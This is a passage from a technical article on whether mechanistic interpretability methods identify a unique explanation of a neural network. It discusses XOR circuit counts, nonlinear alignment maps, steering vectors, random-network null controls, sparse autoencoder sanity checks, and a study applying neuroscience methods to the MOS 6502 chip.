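- The questions that an explanation has to answer, with a weight for each. One question might be what the network outputs on an ordinary sentence, and another what it would output with a certain head switched off.
- The explanations that are admissible, such as all circuits made of attention heads.
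- The measure of error, D, which is the distance between an explanation's answer and the network's.

Let N(q) be the network's answer to a question q, and S(q) the answer that an explanation e gives. The error of the explanation is the weighted average over all the questions:

L(e) = E[D(N(q), S(q))].

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only admissible one with the lowest error, apart from harmless differences. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, they form an equivalence class. If even the lowest error is high, the problem is misspecification.

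Many familiar scores are special cases. For example, interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1 − L(e) when the questions are interchange interventions and D is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Whether an explanation is identifiable depends on the questions as well as the network, because a different choice of questions can produce a different equivalence class.

### A network with two paths

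*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a network whose input x is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy x, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. The table compares the whole network with the possible circuits. Neurons outside a circuit stay at 0, so intervening on them has no effect.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 0, with A set to 1 | x = 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
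| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit of A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit of A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit of B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns are an ordinary faithfulness test, and three circuits pass it. A preference for small circuits narrows these to two, one containing only A and the other only B. Swapping the two neurons doesn't change the network, so no preference that treats them alike can choose between them. The last two columns rule out both single-neuron circuits. Setting A to 1 while x is 0 is an interchange intervention, because A takes the value 1 when x is 1.

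This ambiguity comes from overdetermination, where several parts of the network are each enough to produce the behaviour. Resolving it calls for more varied questions about the network. Underspecification can occur even in a network with no redundancy, when the admissible explanations are so flexible that many of them fit the evidence. Probes with more weights than training examples have this problem, and the remedy is to admit fewer explanations.

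### Counting the explanations of XOR

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to list the possible circuits and test each one. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They looked for explanations in two ways.

In the first, they began with circuits, running each possible part of the network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", the neuron is an OR gate. If only activations above 1.5 count, it is an AND gate. An interpretation is valid if the gates, taken in order, agree with the network's activations at every step. This rules out many interpretations, but the circuits still had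 an average of 535.8 valid ones each, and 45,543 in total.

In the second, Méloux and colleagues started from algorithms. There are many ways to build XOR, such as "at least one input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps with an IIA of 1. They found such mappings for both algorithms, 159 in total after excluding any that a broader mapping already covered (they call the remaining ones minimal).

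The total of 45,543 overstates the ambiguity in one respect. All 85 circuits share the same inputs and output, and it may not matter much which of two similar neurons acts as the AND gate. But the two algorithms make different claims about how the network computes XOR, and both pass the same test. The total is also incomplete, because Méloux and colleagues didn't look for gates spread over several neurons.

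They repeated the search on many networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which they found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

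Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because the network had less spare capacity for each function. The number fell significantly as the number of functions rose to four, with no clear change after that.

Toy networks may be misleading, because a network that only computes XOR has a lot of unused capacity, while a language model has to do a huge number of tasks with the same weights. The number of explanations falls as a network is trained on more tasks, which supports this objection. But it also grows with network size, and language models are both much larger and trained on many more tasks. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

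They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The network ended in a small block of layers with three neurons each, and they found 3,209 valid circuits in that block alone. If the rest of the network contains a valid circuit, there are at least 3,209 ways to complete it. The problem can therefore occur with realistic data, but the block they searched was about as small as the XOR network, so the result is weak evidence about large circuits.

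### Maps that can match anything

Interchange interventions settled the two-path example, but their results depend on how one matches an algorithm's variables to a network's activations. The simplest method assigns each variable to a group of neurons. A more flexible method uses an alignment map to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates, and converts the result back. The map must be reversible, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit its complexity.

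Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves it perfectly. Their theorem assumes that:

1. One could list all the possible inputs, as is true of texts.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
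4. The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.

For example, the algorithm for choosing between two names has a variable P, the place of the repeated name. Each sentence has different activations, so a map could give sentence 17 the coordinates (second, 17) and sentence 42 the coordinates (first, 42). Putting P from sentence 42 into sentence 17 gives (first, 17), which no real sentence produces. The map can therefore convert this combination into unused activations that make the network output the name the algorithm requires. Doing this for every pair of sentences gives an IIA of 1 because the map itself supplies the right answers.

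Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a map from limited data, so they tried to train some.

Sutter and colleagues first trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of number lists were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares each pair separately fitted much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept the results of the comparisons. With nonlinear maps, it fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so the fit no longer indicated where those results were kept. The most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80% even on a randomly initialised network. The one exception was an algorithm that starts by copying the first list, which scored about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues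 attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps.

They then tested the name task on Pythia, a family of open language models. Nonlinear maps achieved a perfect IIA on models with random weights. The maps also matched the algorithm, though less well, to two trained models that were too small to do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task. A larger model learned the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map achieved an almost perfect IIA from the start of training.

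With linear maps, the score followed that model's own progress much more closely. A linear map can't easily act as a lookup table, so a high score is more informative. But using only linear maps assumes that the network represents the relevant variables along straight directions. Researchers have found that networks represent some variables in other ways, and in those cases a linear map may miss the algorithm the network uses. Linear maps can also mislead, since they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

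Testing a map on new cases helps if they differ enough from the cases it was trained on. The maps did well on new sentences, but when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. A map that had found the variable the model uses for this task should have worked for the new names too.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a list of numbers added to one layer's activations to change a model's behaviour. To make a model more formal, for example, a researcher can average its activations on formal prompts, subtract the average on informal ones, and add the difference while the model is writing. Even if this works, the vector may not be the model's representation of formality.

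Suppose a network's later layers compute 2h₁ + h₂ from three activations, so h₃ has no effect. Adding (1, 0, 0) to the activations raises the result by 2, and so does adding (0, 2, 0) or (1, 0, 50). *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) generalises this example. Adding a steering vector v with strength α changes the model's output scores by approximately αJv, where J contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the activations. If moving the activations along a direction v₀ doesn't change the scores, then Jv₀ = 0, and v plus any multiple of v₀ has the same effect as v. Infinitely many vectors therefore have that effect.

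The algebra is correct for small changes, but real models may not have any directions that their later layers ignore completely. J has many more rows than columns, because a model has more possible tokens than activations in a layer, so such a direction need not exist. J also depends on the prompt, and a direction that doesn't matter for one prompt may matter for another. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that the outputs respond strongly to only a small share of directions, which makes the others sloppy.

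They tested a Llama model and a Qwen model on five traits, including formality and truthfulness. They added random vectors at right angles to each steering vector and used classifiers to score the resulting text. On average, this changed the trait scores by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible effect. But in one set of prompts, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness were about 0.7, which they attribute to noisy classifiers. Steering vectors from two different methods also had similar effects on the trait scores, even when they pointed in partly opposite directions, though two vectors can also have similar effects because neither changes the scores much.

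The added vectors affected the models' output. In Qwen, they changed the scores for the next token by 85% to 105% as much as the steering vector did, and in Llama by 54% to 84%. The scores would not have changed if the later layers were insensitive to these vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the scores even more, but replacement also removes the steering vector. For formality in Llama, the steering vector changed the scores by 119 units and the added vector by 64. If these changes are at right angles, removing one and adding the other would change the scores by √(119² + 64²) ≈ 135 units, close to the 137 that Venkatesh and Kurapath measured for the replacement.

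Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated that between 86% and 94% of directions have no effect on the output. They based this on how little the activations varied along those directions over 200 prompts, which is weak evidence, since some of the directions could be dormant pathways. They acknowledge that they haven't proved that the directions with little variation are the same as the directions with no effect.

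Their experiments therefore support the weaker claim that quite different vectors can have similar effects on a trait. That is still a good reason not to treat a successful steering vector as the model's only representation of that trait.

### Two sets of heads in Mamba-2

In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) found a similar problem when they tried to locate a mechanism in Mamba-2, a language model that carries a compressed summary of the text forward instead of attending to earlier tokens. Each of its heads has a gate that controls how strongly a token changes the summary. Many gates open unusually wide at boundaries, such as the start of a text or a new line.

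Jiang and Zhang chose one set of heads whose gates responded to the start of a text but not to other boundaries, and another set with the highest activations. In the model with 2.7 billion parameters, the sets shared only 13 of 254 heads. They then ablated each set and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token than when they ablated the same number of random heads. The results are in nats, and an increase of 1 nat means the probability of the right token typically fell by a factor of about 2.7.

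| Model and prediction | Start-of-text set | High-activation set | Start-of-text set without shared heads | High-activation set without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3 billion, new lines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7 billion, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7 billion, new lines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

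The high-activation set did at least as much damage as the start-of-text set in every case, so the start-of-text heads aren't the only important ones. But the two sets are less independent than their small overlap suggests. The last row is the only one where both sets did more damage than random heads once the shared heads were excluded. In the third row, the 13 shared heads account for most of the high-activation set's effect.

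This also looks different from the two-path network, where removing either path makes no difference because the other is enough. Here, removing either set does damage, so the two sets may be parts of one larger mechanism. If so, each search found only part of it, and a researcher who ran only one search could easily have mistaken that part for the whole.

One of Jiang and Zhang's pre-registered predictions was that at least three of four other measures of this boundary effect would agree with their own about which heads or channels it involves. They defined agreement as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either, and predicted a value above 0.4. The prediction failed, with agreement between 0.07 and 0.15 in all seven models, compared with about 0.05 by chance. The choice of measure therefore affects the result even before any heads are removed.

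Jiang and Zhang didn't find the same pattern in four Pythia models or in Mamba-1, where each channel has its own gate. They suspect that Mamba-2's shared gates cause the pattern, but the models also differ in other ways. The results for Mamba-1 are also somewhat ambiguous, because ablating either the start-of-text channels or a different set of channels with strong gate activity stopped its largest version from retrieving a fact from earlier in the text.

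### Narrowing the choice

The most direct remedy for overdetermination is to use more varied interventions. If at least one admissible explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can only shrink the equivalence class or leave it unchanged, so making the set easier by removing questions never makes an explanation more identifiable. The interventions to add are obvious in the two-path network, but in a language model the redundant paths may depend on the context. Jiang and Zhang recommend a check that takes little effort: find a second set of components by another method and ablate the parts that the two sets don't share.

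Restricting explanations to one class, such as linear maps or small circuits, helps with underspecification. But if only one explanation remains, that may be due to the restriction rather than the evidence. A researcher could even choose a class that guarantees that their favourite explanation fits best. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore asks researchers to state their chosen class and report the error of its best explanation. A high error shows that the class is too narrow, but a low error doesn't show that the restriction is correct.

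Choosing the simplest explanation is popular but can select the wrong one. In the two-path network, choosing the simplest circuit would rule out the one with both neurons, which is the only correct description of how the network responds to interventions. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their XOR networks. They also doubt that one extra neuron is enough reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

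When none of this leaves a single explanation, researchers can report the whole equivalence class. A list of 45,543 explanations is no use to most readers, but a description of what they have in common might be useful. Modellers in biology do something similar with parameter sets that fit the data equally well. For a large network, nobody can list the whole class, so the explanations a team finds may agree only because its method misses the ones that differ. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests giving each explanation a probability and updating it with each experiment. If the evidence can't separate two explanations, their relative probabilities still depend on what the researchers assumed at the start.

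### When two explanations are the same

Counting explanations requires a rule for when two of them are really the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They turn this into a test of whether two networks work in the same way, which doesn't require anyone to know what that way is:

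1. Make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the interpretation.
2. Measure how similar two networks' activations are, by how well a linear transformation can turn one set into the other.
3. Check whether each network is more similar to a variant of itself than to the other network. If the two share an interpretation, this should happen about half the time.
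4. Repeat with many variants and calculate a score called congruity, which is 1 if it happens half the time and 0 if it always happens.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose workings they knew. They designed six ways to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each design. Four of the designs sort the list and two count duplicates. Congruity was high between networks with the same design. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting designs, so it also reflected how closely the designs were related.

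They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the name task, for which earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If this result holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that works in the same way.

The test requires an existing circuit, because researchers have to know which components are safe to change. For the name task, Sun and Toneva used circuits from earlier research. If several circuits fit, the result may depend on which one the researchers start with.

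The definition of equivalence must also limit what counts as implementing an interpretation. If any alignment map were allowed, every network that meets the conditions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem would implement every algorithm for its task, and all those algorithms would count as equivalent. Sun and Toneva likewise found that equivalence has absurd consequences unless one first fixes the level of detail for describing a network.

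## Would the method find an explanation in a random network?

A laboratory that tests drinking water for bacteria also tests sterile water as a negative control. If the sterile sample comes back positive, the procedure produces false alarms, and the technicians stop trusting their other positives. Researchers who study neural networks can do the same by running their whole analysis on a null model, a system built to lack the mechanism they hope to find. The usual choice is a copy of the network with random weights. The nonlinear alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues tested fail this check because they matched an algorithm perfectly to models with random weights.

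Researchers can use null models, such as random networks, to estimate how often a method returns a convincing explanation when there is nothing to find. If it does so for nine out of ten random networks, a convincing explanation of a trained network is very little evidence that the method has found something real.

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that these maps can still look plausible when the network's weights are randomised. Around the same time, other researchers found that probes could recover linguistic information from randomised representations with surprising accuracy. One response was the control task, in which researchers give every word a meaningless label ("dog" is always 1, "run" is always 0) and train a probe to predict it. A probe that does well on this task is memorising words, so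 only its extra accuracy on the real task counts as evidence that the network encodes linguistic information.

### Film reviews in an untrained network

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers gave random weights to BERT, a Google language model, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged the activations over each sentence and looked for correlations between the main directions of variation in each layer and whether the review was positive. Some correlations were statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance.

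The correlations come from the same error as in the 2009 salmon study, and correcting for the number of tests should remove them. The probe would still succeed after that correction, because the activations do contain information about sentiment. A random network still turns each word into its own list of numbers, so a review containing "awful" has a different average from one containing "superb", and a probe can learn the difference. Its success doesn't show that the network works out the sentiment. More data wouldn't resolve this, because it would only make the probe more accurate.

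### Ranking the real network among random ones

The remedy is to compare the real network with random networks instead of with guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a Monte Carlo test for this:

1. Choose a null model and a score, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences.
2. Run the method on the real network and record its score.
3. Draw B random copies from the null model. Run the entire method on each, including any fitting or searching, and record the scores.
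4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the real network, and calculate

p = (1 + number of such copies) / (B + 1).

If the real network is no better than the copies, it is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so it comes first with probability 1/(B + 1). This is the smallest p-value the test can give, which is 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100. Twenty copies are therefore enough for one test at the 5% threshold, but testing 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction requires at least 239.

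The researchers tried the test on three kinds of probe, using 100 random copies. On 1,000 film-review sentences, the probes for every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the probes for the random copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the copies grew in the later layers and a larger sample might have made it significant.

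Probes for parts of speech do significantly better on BERT than on its randomized copies only in the middle layers. Many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs, so a probe that can identify the word can often infer its part of speech, and random layers preserve the information needed to identify the word.

The last probe used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that initially represent each token), and only their later layers were random. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to 38% by the end, while the trained layers did slightly better. In the final layers, the real model was about 25 standard deviations above the copies. The improvement is modest, but the evidence for it is very strong because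 the copies differ so little from each other.

### What to randomise

Each null model removes something different, so the same score can pass one test and fail another:

| Null model | What it keeps | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the inputs | Whether the result needs any training |
| Trained embeddings with random layers | The above and the learned embeddings | Whether the layers add anything to the embeddings |
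| One re-initialised block | Everything learned elsewhere | Whether the result depends on what that block learned |
| Rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Whether the result depends on particular neurons |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | Whether the method could fit arbitrary labels as well |
| Early checkpoint (a copy saved during training) | The architecture and the training so far | Whether the result appears before the network can do the task |

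Some nulls are useless for testing some methods. Rotating all the activations together preserves their positions relative to one another, so a linear probe can usually recover the same information afterwards. Rotation is therefore a good test of a claim about single neurons but a poor test of a linear probe. Shuffling the labels exposes a probe flexible enough to memorise them, but it wouldn't have exposed the problem in the random BERT, where a probe trained on the true labels can use real differences between words.

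### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Its decoder holds the directions d, which researchers treat as candidate features. Its encoder calculates their strengths z, nearly all of which are 0 for any one token. Training brings the sum as close to x as possible while keeping the number of active features small.

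An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually use a language model to interpret them. The model reads texts in which a feature is active and writes a description. It then predicts, from the description alone, where else the feature is active. If the predictions are accurate, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control where each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared, the scores were close to chance. The score therefore measures a consistent relationship between the text and the activations, which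 a network can have without training.

The overlap isn't universal. Random versions of the smallest Pythia model scored noticeably lower than the trained version. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work that found clear differences between trained and random networks, in one-layer transformers and in models of chess.

Even where the scores overlapped, the features differed. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature active only on "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models, but the random models' features stayed specific to one or a few tokens. "The word Tuesday" is an accurate description of such a feature, so the feature scores well even though the network has computed nothing of interest. Heap and colleagues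 conclude that a high average score isn't enough to show that an SAE has found learned computations. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. If a benchmark really measures how well an SAE has learned a network's features, an SAE that can't learn them properly should do much worse on it. They compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

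- In one, the directions stayed at their random starting values, and only the encoder's weights and some constants could learn.
- In another, each direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value had to stay above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)
- In the last, the encoder's weights stayed random, so chance largely determined which texts would activate each feature.

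The table gives results for one type of SAE with 73,728 features, trained on a middle layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing measures how accurately a single feature predicts a concept, such as the language of a text. Editing tests whether swapping features can change one fact without changing others. For example, after a swap between "Paris" and "Tokyo", the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language of Paris.

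| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues go too far in saying that their baselines match trained SAEs. The best baseline on each measure scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, but no single baseline achieved all three scores. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

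The probing result still counts against the benchmark. Guessing scores 0.5, so random directions achieve about 87% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. The benchmark has a form of the multiple-comparisons problem because, as Korznikov and colleagues point out, among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

The editing scores are harder to interpret. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. In a Llama model, a baseline with an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy at chance still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The 0.55 for random directions in Gemma is therefore close to the score for no editing. Only the version with directions near their random start does as well as the trained SAE.

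That version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have one of 0.6 to a real feature at right angles to that value, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a layer with 2,304 activations, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so training could align each direction with a real feature nearly 30 times as closely as chance would. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature, but this doesn't rule out partial alignment. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting value to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68, but that minimum still allows an alignment of 0.31. The good editing score may therefore come from features that the SAE partly learned.

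Korznikov and colleagues also consider the objection that SAEs might represent concepts with groups of features. When they let the probe use five features instead of one, the best baseline in each setting was only 3.0% to 7.9% behind the trained SAE, and they see this small gap as evidence against the objection. But the gap was wider with five features than with one in five of the six settings, which gives the objection some support. They present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs in general.

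Controls of this kind take a lot of computing. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so a Monte Carlo test with 20 random copies would take ten days for a single layer.

### Autoencoders on artificial data

Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations to compare an SAE's features with, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from features they chose. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding an average of about 20 feature directions from a set of 3,200. They gave every SAE the correct number of features and the correct average number of active ones, which nobody could do for a real network.

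When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK, which uses the same number of features for every input, recovered 43% of the true features. The other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none. One of those three found 3 of the 3,200 features but still explained about 67% of the variance.

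Reconstruction can succeed without recovery because different combinations of directions can add up to the same result. Someone who is 3 kilometres east and 4 kilometres north of home may have walked those two legs or a single straight line of 5 kilometres, and you can't tell which from their position. With 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, there are far more alternatives.

TopK's near-perfect result shows that the data with equally common features contained enough information to recover them, so the other SAEs failed at a task that was possible. These features were independent of each other, which is unrealistic, but TopK also came out ahead on a separate benchmark with correlated features. On Gemma's activations, however, handicapped versions of TopK again came close to the fully trained one, so these results don't make TopK the solution for language models.

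### Random circuits

Random weights are an awkward null model for a circuit, because an untrained network doesn't perform the task that the circuit is supposed to explain. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues therefore used random parts of the trained network in several tests. They examined two circuits that programmers had built into small transformers and four that researchers had found in trained ones, including Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing between two names.

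Three of the tests are strict. Equivalence requires the circuit and the whole model to outperform each other about equally often. Independence requires that removing the circuit leaves a model whose performance is unrelated to the whole model's. Minimality requires every connection in the circuit to matter more than connections on random paths that the researchers add to it.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
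|---|---|---|---|
| Both built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing between two names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass means only that the test didn't detect a fault. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real faults, so a circuit might pass because the sample was too small.

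Every component of the name circuit passed Wang and colleagues' minimality test, but the circuit failed Shi and colleagues' test, which defines necessity differently. Wang and colleagues allowed other components to be removed first, so a backup head counted as necessary if it mattered once the main heads were gone. Shi and colleagues removed one connection at a time from the intact circuit, where a backup head contributes little. They could delete about 20% of the name circuit's connections, and about half of the later-year circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

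They also compared the circuits with 100 random ones of various sizes. The name circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But if a circuit had 50 essential connections, and each had a 90% chance of being in a random circuit, a random circuit would include all 50 only 0.5% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that the name circuit's connections matter, but weaker evidence that the model's other connections don't.

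In another test, removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing equally large random sets of connections from the rest of the network. But for the name and later-year circuits, removing the whole model did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This happened when Shi and colleagues replaced the removed parts with activations from altered inputs, but not when they used zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it.

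*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* later described this work as the closest existing version of the testing it recommends, and proposed extending the practice to other kinds of explanation. Its own experiments apply the Monte Carlo test only to probes.

### Too strict or too lax

One objection to using random networks as null models is that they can preserve structure from their input. Suppose a layer's input is x = Dz, where z is a list of features, most of them 0, and the columns of D are their directions. A layer with random weights W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. This changes only the features' directions, so an SAE can still look for the same features. In simulations by Heap and colleagues, passing data through random nonlinear layers even made it look sparser. An SAE that finds word features in a random network may therefore be describing that network correctly.

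This makes random weights too strict a null for some claims. If a trained network uses information that was already in its input, a probe for that information may do no better on the trained network than on a copy with random weights. The parts-of-speech test had this problem, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that the layers that failed the test lack the information.

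For other claims, the same null is too lax. Randomizing the weights destroys everything the network learned, so even a wrong explanation can outperform a random network. For example, either of the wrong single-neuron circuits in the two-path network would reproduce the behaviour much better than most random networks would.

How researchers randomise the weights also matters. Heap and colleagues found that SAE results for a trained model were closer to those for random weights with the same mean and variance than to those for the model's actual starting weights. Comparing only against the starting weights could therefore make a method look more discriminating than it is. For a claim about a particular mechanism, a good null keeps as much of the trained network as possible. An early checkpoint that already represents words well but can't yet do the task is a stricter comparison than random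 weights, so outperforming it is better evidence for the mechanism.

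## Do the methods recover mechanisms that are already known?

Researchers can check a method for explaining complex systems by applying it to a system whose workings are already known, then counting what it finds and what it misses. This is a positive control. A laboratory that tests water for bacteria uses one when it tests a sample with added bacteria as well as a sterile one. If the test misses the added bacteria, the laboratory can't put much trust in a clean result for drinking water.

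Suppose a known circuit has 20 connections, and a method returns 30, of which 15 belong to the circuit. The method's recall, the share of the circuit's connections that it found, is 75%. Its precision, the share of the returned connections that belong to the circuit, is 50%. Both numbers are necessary, because a method that returns every connection in the network has perfect recall.

### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

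In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding numbers held in small stores called registers. The adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors that act as switches.

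An earlier team had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Their simulation was accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording therefore had the complete wiring diagram, a recording of every transistor, and the ability to break any part. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were three behaviours of an animal. The simulator started each game and ran it for ten seconds with nobody playing.

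They first imitated lesion studies, which infer what a brain region does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while damaging any one of another 1,565 made no difference. For 186 others, the damage stopped only one game. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game. The usual reasoning would still label some of them "Donkey Kong transistors", because a transistor can look specific to Donkey Kong if the other two games don't need its operation while they start.

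The other analyses had mixed results:

| Analysis | What it suggested | How the chip works |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves, which show how often a transistor switches on at each brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors are strongly tuned to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in brightness, and the pattern probably reflects different stages of the game |
| Correlations between pairs of 64 transistors | The transistors are almost independent | Groups of transistors switch together far more than independence allows |
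| Average activity of each region | The regions have rhythms much like those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | The registers influence the accumulator (which holds results), but in Pitfall the accumulator doesn't influence the registers | The influence runs both ways |
| Dimensionality reduction, which summarises all the transistors with six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock, and one follows its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

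Several of these findings are true. An analysis of the wiring diagram also correctly picked out transistors that store information and others that mostly invert a signal. But none of the analyses led to the account of fetching, decoding and executing instructions that engineering students learn. Jonas and Kording conclude that their results fell well short of a satisfying understanding. That is partly a judgement, since they didn't set a score for understanding in advance. The lesion and tuning-curve results are stronger evidence against the methods, because interpreting them in the usual way leads to false claims about what particular transistors do, and in a brain nobody would have known that such claims were false.

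### Was it a fair test?

Neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors, and work in parallel on a much larger scale, so findings from a chip may not generalise to a brain. Jonas and Kording agree that one should be sceptical about generalising, but they point out that many of the differences make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor, while a brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It also behaves the same way every time, and experimenters have full access to it.

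The chip results are good evidence against blaming the failures on noise or a shortage of data. They are weaker evidence against a method that relies on something brains have and chips lack. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that tuning curves may be more justified in brains, where areas are arguably more specialised, although they suspect this specialisation may be an illusion.

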